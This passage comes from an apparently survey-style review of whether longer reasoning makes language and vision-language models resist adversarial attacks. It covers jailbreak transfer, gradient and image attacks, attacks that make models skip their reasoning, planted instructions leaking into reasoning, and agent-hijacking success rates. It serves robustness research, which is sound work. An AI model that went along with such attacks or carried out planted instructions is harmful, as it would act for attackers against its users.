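All 80 prompts tried at level 5 came from levels with less reasoning, so that row is a proper transfer test, with a recovery rate of 81%. When testers attacked level 5 directly, they still found 20 prompts that worked. They needed about twice as many attempts as at level 1, with roughly 4% succeeding instead of 9%. More reasoning therefore helps against direct attacks, but much less than the recovery rate suggests.

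Even the 81% is hard to interpret. The model's answers vary from run to run, so a prompt that worked once may later fail at the same level. Rerunning each prompt at its own level would have shown how much of the failure was due to chance, but the results cover only the other levels. Each row also uses a different set of prompts. Those tried at level 1 all came from higher levels, where successful attacks were harder to find, so they may have been stronger.

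*Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained against a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, at medium reasoning effort. Without further training, the attacker worked about as well at low and high effort. On one set of agent tasks, where the model acts on a user's behalf, single attempts succeeded 18.3% of the time at medium effort, 19.4% at low effort and 17.6% at high effort. Given ten attempts, the attacker succeeded on 45.0% of tasks at medium effort and 43.6% at high effort.

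The attacker's successes show that the model is still vulnerable at high effort. The attacker had never trained against high effort, and an attacker that had might do better. But the experiment started at medium effort, so it doesn't show how well attacks on a model that answers immediately would transfer.

### Attacks made anew at each level

Zaremba and colleagues used an automated attacker that had up to 25 attempts at each problem and learned from its failures. On the mathematics tasks, more reasoning by the model made the attacker less successful. This is better evidence of resistance than the fixed attacks provide, because the attacker could adapt to the model, but 25 attempts is a small search.

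They also tried a more powerful attack that requires access to the model's internals. It used gradients to optimise the numerical representation of the attacker's text, based on reasoning sampled at various lengths. More reasoning helped in nearly all of these tasks, but a sufficiently large attack still worked well at every reasoning length tested. In one example, the model correctly reasoned its way to 259 but then answered 42, as the attacker wanted, which shows that correct reasoning does not protect a model if the attack can act on the final answer.

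McDonald and colleagues ran PGD on images and counted the steps it needed to make a model misdescribe an object. They added computation by repeating a sentence in the prompt up to five times, rather than by letting the model reason. These are the averages over 12 combinations of image and question, at a budget of 64/255:

| Model | Training on attacked images | Steps with no added sentence | Steps with five repeats |
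|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained most, as McDonald and colleagues had predicted. At the smaller budget of 16/255, FARE also benefited, with the number of steps rising from 18.8 to 27.2. They attribute this to the attacked images being closer to FARE's training images.

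But the repeated sentence gave the correct answer, stating for a picture of a football that the ball was round, and the prompt told the model to trust the text if it disagreed with the image. A model could therefore resist the attack by relying on the sentence, without recovering anything from the image. Adversarial examples may also still exist even if the attack needs more steps. At 64/255 the perturbation is no longer slight, and successful attacks on Delta2 visibly turned the ball into a cube.

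### Attacked photographs and robust models

Zaremba and colleagues and McDonald and colleagues both used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered, within a perturbation budget of 16/255, to fool a group of stand-in models. The images stayed the same at every level of reasoning. McDonald and colleagues report that more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate on o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, from 46% to 39%, a difference of 14 images. The model also became more accurate on the clean versions.

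McDonald and colleagues tested five other models with and without a written description of the image before the answer. The first three chose from 30 labels and the last two from 1,000:

| Model | Clean, immediate answer | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, immediate answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
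| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

They found a statistically significant gain on attacked images only for FARE and Delta2, the two models trained on attacks, and take this as support for their hypothesis. But the difference between models is less clear, since FARE gained 9.5 points and LLaVA 6.5, a difference of six images.

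Another explanation, suggested by the clean results, is that reasoning made the models better at classifying photographs in general, and that the robust models kept this benefit because the attack had barely affected them. Delta2 scored 62.0% on both clean and attacked images before reasoning, so there was no overall loss to correct. Reasoning widened the gap between clean and attacked accuracy by 4.5 to 6 points in the three models without robust training. It did not narrow the gap by more than half a point in any of the five models.

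Reasoning may be unable to correct a badly misread image. In one example, LLaVA described an attacked photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, received only this description and answered "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. Delta2 described the same image as a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude named the wrong species at low effort but correctly answered "American coot" at high effort.

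McDonald and colleagues also lightly trained the image-reading part of a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, on attacked images. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly raised the trained model's accuracy on Attack-Bard, but the original model gained little. This supports the claim that robust vision and longer reasoning work well together. It would be evidence that reasoning corrects the effect of an attack only if accuracy rose more on attacked images than on clean ones. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses how a model learns to read images, and identifies large-scale training on attacked images and text as the critical factor for strong robustness.

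### Attacks on the reasoning itself

In most image defences the experimenter fixes k, but a reasoning model's input can affect how long it reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that shortened the reasoning and made other attacks more successful, especially on o1-mini. At every requested reasoning level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

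More reasoning also failed to help when the rules were ambiguous. However long the model reasoned, the automated attacker usually needed only a few attempts to reword a harmful request and get an answer that the scoring program counted as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, since many of these answers may not have broken the model's rules. They expect reasoning to help a model apply clear rules but not to fill in missing ones.

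An attacker can also make a model skip its reasoning. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, found that written reasoning modestly protected models against existing image attacks. They then designed an attack that made the models answer without reasoning, and it did considerably more damage than those attacks.

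Wu and colleagues found that the benefit of reasoning reversed when they scored the reasoning text instead of the final answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, R1-Qwen-14B, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. They explain this with a simple probability. If every token has at least a chance p of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

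1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

This result is consistent with the improvement in final answers, because one score measures the reasoning and the other measures the answer. A model that mentions a planted instruction while deciding to ignore it can fail on its reasoning and pass on its answer. Wu and colleagues accept that such a failure matters little if the attacker only wants to change the answer. But it is serious if the reasoning is visible and contains a password, since later steps can't undo the leak.

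Hiding the reasoning does not help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this case by letting models call outside tools partway through their reasoning. The share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

### Newer models with reasoning on and off

More recent comparisons of the same model with different amounts of reasoning point in both directions. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's later results, and from *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026):

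| Model | Test | Attack success, less reasoning | Attack success, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Harmful requests | 1.55% | 0.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planted instructions, computer use | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Planted instructions, computer use | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| Qwen-Flash | Planted instructions, office tasks | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Qwen-Flash | Planted instructions, banking tasks | 33.3% | 66.0% |

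The Claude differences are small, but attack success on Qwen-Flash's banking tasks doubled. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* attributes this to reasoning improving the model's ability to carry out the attacker's instructions but not its ability to detect them. VentureBeat reported a related result from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, attacks on the model's browser use succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning and apparently never without it.

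Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence about the effect of the reasoning steps, because the models also differ in training. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded on average 42.51% of the time against reasoning models and 45.53% against similar models without reasoning, but the differences for particular attacks were much larger, in both directions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most held up better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them.

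Some newer models reason in internal activations instead of written text. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the text-only versions were much easier to fool than models that write out their reasoning. In the versions that also read images, replacing the internal reasoning steps with zeros hardly changed accuracy. If the steps affect the answer so little, an attack on f_0 should transfer to f_k almost unchanged.
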